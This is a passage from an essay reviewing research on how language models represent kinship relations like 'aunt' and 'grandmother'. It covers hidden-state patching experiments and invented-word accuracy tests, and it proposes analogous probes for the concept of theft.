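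*Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) describes a dataset of the same design, with 24 people and 12 relations, in which "aunt" is a single label. A network could learn from such data who is whose aunt without discovering the chain of relations that defines the word. The paper therefore adds chains with explicit definitions, such as the sister of one's mother.

Real families also don't always fit the definitions, so *Less but Sufficient* (2026) sorts kinship questions by whether the stated facts determine the answer. Of 2,307 questions that avoid ambiguous step-relatives and in-laws, only 330 also avoid inferring that two people are siblings from one shared parent, an inference that fails for half-siblings. The English terms are not universal either. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) lists 25 kinship relations that have their own word in at least one of Hindi, Tamil and Korean. *On the Optimality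 of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes that some Korean terms depend on the speaker's gender. A bundle for those terms would have to include a property of the speaker. A multilingual model could have features more specific than "aunt", which a researcher looking only for the English categories would miss.

### Mosaics of hidden states

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studies how models store family relationships described in a prompt. A typical prompt states that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. The model must then answer a question such as who Carol's grandmother is. The instructions say that everyone is female.

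The researchers tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The tests covered family trees and other relations, such as being older than someone or east of somewhere. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer the relations that the prompt left unstated, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The experiments described here used Gemma 3 27B, with 50 trials per condition, and most gave similar results in the other models that could do the task.

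A *mosaic* is a set of hidden states assembled from different prompts. For the first experiment, Qin and colleagues wrote a second prompt with the same structure, in which Daisy has a daughter, Eve, and Eve has a daughter, Fiona. At every layer, they replaced the hidden states for the first mention of Beth in the original prompt with those for the first mention of Eve in the second. They then kept the mosaic fixed and asked the model questions about Eve. Different accounts of how models store families predict different answers.

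| What the model stores | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each daughter that names her mother | Daisy | Nobody |
| The order of the words | Alice | Nobody |
| Two separate mother-daughter pairs, linked only by the name Beth | Alice | Nobody |
| One family with three places, each with a name attached | Alice | Carol |

The model answered that Eve's mother was Alice and Eve's daughter was Carol, as the last account predicts. It still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. If the hidden states for "Eve" had included her mother's name, the model should have answered "Daisy", but that name gained almost no probability. The second and third accounts explain Alice but not Carol, because the second mention of Beth, the one next to Carol, is still in the mosaic. In two further experiments, Qin and colleagues swapped the word-position information that Alice's and Beth's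 states might carry, and the answers barely changed.

When asked who Alice's daughter is, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve. This also fits the last account, since the model would do this if both names were attached to the same place in the family.

The next experiment tested whether name and place combine by addition:

state(name, place) ≈ f(name) + g(place)

Qin and colleagues took Daisy's hidden states from a prompt in which she was the granddaughter and subtracted her hidden states from a prompt in which she was the grandmother. This cancels out her name and leaves the difference between the two roles. When they added this difference to Alice's states and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles. The same happened in most other settings, with exceptions among comparisons such as who is older.

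This formula resembles Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors, and the experiments build on theirs. It is evidence that models separate a relation from its participants. It doesn't show that "grandmother" is itself a sum of simpler properties, because the formula adds a name and a place. The vector for a place might not be specific to families, since it could represent something like "the first person mentioned". Because every person was female, the experiment couldn't have revealed a separate contribution from sex.

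### Combining relations before or after the question

Qin and colleagues used another mosaic to test when a model combines two relations. They compared the original prompt, in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter, with one that states that Alice has a mother, Beth, which makes Carol Alice's sister. Both prompts end by stating that Beth has a daughter, Carol, so the researchers moved the hidden states for "has daughter Carol" from the sister prompt into the granddaughter prompt.

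If the model had worked out Carol's place in the whole family as it read, those states would lead it to answer that she is Alice's sister. If it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol, and combined the links when it reached the question, it should still answer that she is Alice's granddaughter. The answers generally matched the granddaughter prompt across most models and relations.

Most of the exceptions were in the family trees. When Qin and colleagues moved states in the opposite direction, from the granddaughter prompt into the sister prompt, some of Gemma's answers matched the granddaughter prompt. The edit also disrupted its answer about whether Beth was Carol's mother, although both prompts state this relation. The transplanted states must therefore have contained more than the link between Beth and Carol. They likely also contained the combined relation between Alice and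 Carol. Other answers from the same mosaic matched the sister prompt, so the model seems to have had access to both relations. Llama 3.1 70B also produced an exception when states were moved in the original direction.

If the model had a dedicated feature for "granddaughter", computed from parts, we would expect it to store the combined relation in advance. The stored relation could also be a position on a scale, such as two generations below Alice, which would be closer to one entry in a bundle. The mosaics don't distinguish between these possibilities.

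Qin and colleagues also edited the information that attention heads retrieve. For questions that ask for a name, they could erase the names from about 99% of this information before the model's performance dropped much. Within the remaining 1%, one set of entries mapped a person's name to her place in the family, and another mapped the place back to the name. They changed Alice's entries in the second set to create what they call a false memory. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it named Daisy as Beth's mother. If Beth is Alice's daughter, then Alice is by definition Beth's mother, so no family tree fits both answers. With yes-or-no questions, a similar edit to the first set changed the answers in both directions.

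### The same families in invented words

If a model applies the definition of "aunt" as an abstract chain of relations, the names of those relations shouldn't matter. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, tested this with 500 small family graphs, each written in two ways. In one version of an example problem, the model reads that Julia is female, that Ben is a parent of Eric, and that Julia and Ben are siblings, and must name Julia's relationship to Eric. The other version defines "nuk" as "is a parent of" and "wug" as "are siblings", then writes the two relationships as nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). The correct answer is "aunt" in both. Invented words can change meaning between problems, and elsewhere in the set "wug" means "is a parent of".

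The graphs covered 15 relations, including cousins, great-aunts and in-laws. The table shows accuracy when the models gave only an answer and when they could first reason for up to 512 tokens.

| Model | Familiar words, answer only | Invented words, answer only | Familiar words, with reasoning | Invented words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
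| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Without reasoning, all four models did worse with invented words, by 5.4 to 35.6 percentage points. Reasoning nearly closed the gap, mostly by improving the answers to the invented versions. The models can evidently use the definitions if they can reason through them before answering.

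Some of the differences have ordinary explanations. Qwen3.8-27B often gave a word that the scoring didn't accept, such as "grandchild" where the answer had to specify sex, but a gap of about 25 points remained when only acceptable answers were counted. Qwen3.8-Max did poorly mainly on graphs with great-aunts and great-uncles. On the 434 graphs without them, it answered 428 correctly in familiar words and 422 in invented ones. The invented versions were also longer and sometimes gave the facts in a different order. Pashby did not test people, who might well also find invented words such as "nuk" and "wug" harder.

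In one problem, Adam and Kevin are married, and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models answered correctly when the problem used familiar words. When it used invented words, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin and uses only one of the two links in the chain. The fourth answered "brother-in-law". Pashby warns that a single problem isn't enough to tell which errors are typical.

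A follow-up experiment suggests that part of the difficulty is finding the right English word at the end. On a harder set of graphs, again without reasoning, listing the 15 permitted answers in the prompt reduced Gemma 4 31B's gap from 35.6 points to 4.0. For Qwen3.8-27B, the list turned a gap of 11.6 points into an advantage of 9.8 for invented words.

One might expect this gap if models reach "aunt" partly through associations with familiar words. A model trained on many sentences about parents, siblings and aunts could activate a feature for "aunt" directly from "parent" and "sibling", but "nuk" never appeared near "aunt" in its training text. The same gap would also appear if the model translated "nuk" into "parent", sometimes got the translation wrong, and then followed the same chain as usual. Pashby makes no claim about the models' internal mechanisms, and his results don't favour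 either explanation.

### Friends of parents of friends

Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, did compare models with people. Their prompts describe six people and say who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child. The question contains a nested description, such as "Amber's parent's friend". In one task, the answer is the person it refers to. In the other, the answer is a formula that shows the structure of the description:

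friend(parent(amber))

Half the prompts replaced the names and relations with arbitrary letters, so that the formula might be x(k(h)).

The researchers gave five models 1,280 prompts each, with descriptions containing two to five relations. The models were GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and a version of that Qwen model trained in reasoning. The human results come from 32 people, who each answered eight questions with two relations. The researchers excluded another eight participants for mistakes on questions with a single relation.

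| Task | People, two relations | Models, two relations | Models, five relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person, ordinary words | 84% | 97% | 87% |
| Name the person, letters | 81% | 84% | 56% |
| Write the formula, ordinary words | 89% | 98% | 96% |
| Write the formula, letters | 53% | 94% | 92% |

Overall, people did better at naming the person than at writing the formula, and the models did the reverse. Evelo and colleagues take this as support for the view that models lack a connection between words and the world outside text. But the comparison is uneven, because people chose the person from a menu but had to type the formula in a notation that most of them probably never use. When the question is in ordinary words, a model can also produce the formula by rearranging those words, without knowing who is related to whom. And in all four conditions with two relations, the average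 model did at least slightly better than the average person.

The models differed more on longer descriptions. With letters, Qwen2.5's accuracy at naming the person fell from 88% with two relations to 25% with five. The version trained in reasoning fell only from 85% to 78%.

The task mostly tests chaining. Every prompt includes a worked example that resolves one relation at a time, and the instructions require answers in the same format. A model can therefore find Amber's parent in the list, write down the name, and then look up that person's friend, without having to represent "Amber's parent's friend" in a single hidden state. It also doesn't need to know what a parent is, because the prompt lists every parent and child by name.

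### What a correct answer leaves open

A model could correctly identify Julia as Eric's aunt in several ways, and accuracy alone, even at 100%, can't distinguish between them. It could follow the chain through Ben and choose the word "aunt" only at the end. It could follow the same chain but activate a dedicated feature for "aunt" and base its answer on that feature. Or it could get the answer from the wording, without representing Ben as an intermediate step.

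The mosaics show that models often combine two links only when a question requires it, but they don't show how a model represents the question. To answer "Who is Carol's grandmother?", the model has to connect the word "grandmother" with a path of two links. It could activate "mother" twice, or it could have a single indivisible direction for "grandmother" that starts a two-step search. Either way, it would combine Alice's link to Beth with Beth's link to Carol, so the mosaics would give the same result.

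Researchers would have to vary the properties in the definition to test whether the model represents them as separate parts. They could include men in the prompts, subtract the hidden states for fathers from those for mothers, and add the difference to the hidden states for a passage about an uncle. If the model then calls him an aunt, and the same change turns nephews into nieces as readily, the terms share a component for sex. To test the chain of relations, they could patch the hidden states for Ben so that he is Eric's neighbour instead of his parent. A late feature for "aunt" should switch off if the model computes it from the two links, and stay on if it responds to family context in general.

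To test the opposite direction, a passage could state only that Julia is Eric's aunt, and the model could be asked how she is related to Eric's parents. If it answers that she is the sister of one of them, it can recover the parts from the whole. But it could have learned that inference separately, as with Fodor's rules linking whole words.

### From aunts to thieves

Theft is harder to test in the same way because its definition depends partly on what people believe and intend. A prompt can state outright that Ben is Eric's parent, but to decide whether Ann stole Bob's bike, a model may have to infer whether Bob agreed, whether Ann thought he would have agreed, and whether she meant to return it. If the model gives the wrong answer, it may have combined the parts badly or misjudged Ann's intentions.

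It may also be unclear whether the answer is wrong. Suppose Ann keeps the bike because she sincerely but mistakenly believes that Bob would have let her. That isn't theft under the Theft Act, but people who use the everyday definition might disagree. Researchers would first need to ask a group of people about each passage and set aside any on which the group disagrees. Kinship also has unclear cases, such as step-relatives and half-siblings, but researchers can exclude them with a few simple rules.

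Kinship and theft also differ in structure. An aunt and her nephew are connected through a third person, whom a mosaic can replace. Theft has no intermediate link, so the experiments on when a model combines two links have no direct equivalent for it. The test for bundles is easier to apply to theft, because consent and intention can vary separately, as sex and generation do.

| | Ann means to keep the bike | Ann means to return it |
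|---|---|---|
| **Bob agrees** | Gift | Loan |
| **Bob doesn't agree** | Theft | Unauthorised borrowing |

If a model represents all four as sums of the same parts, then

v(theft) − v(gift) = v(unauthorised borrowing) − v(loan)

English has common words for a gift, a loan and a theft, but not for unauthorised borrowing, so researchers should compare passages rather than single words. They could then subtract the hidden states for a loan from those for unauthorised borrowing, add the result to those for a gift, and check whether the model describes a theft.
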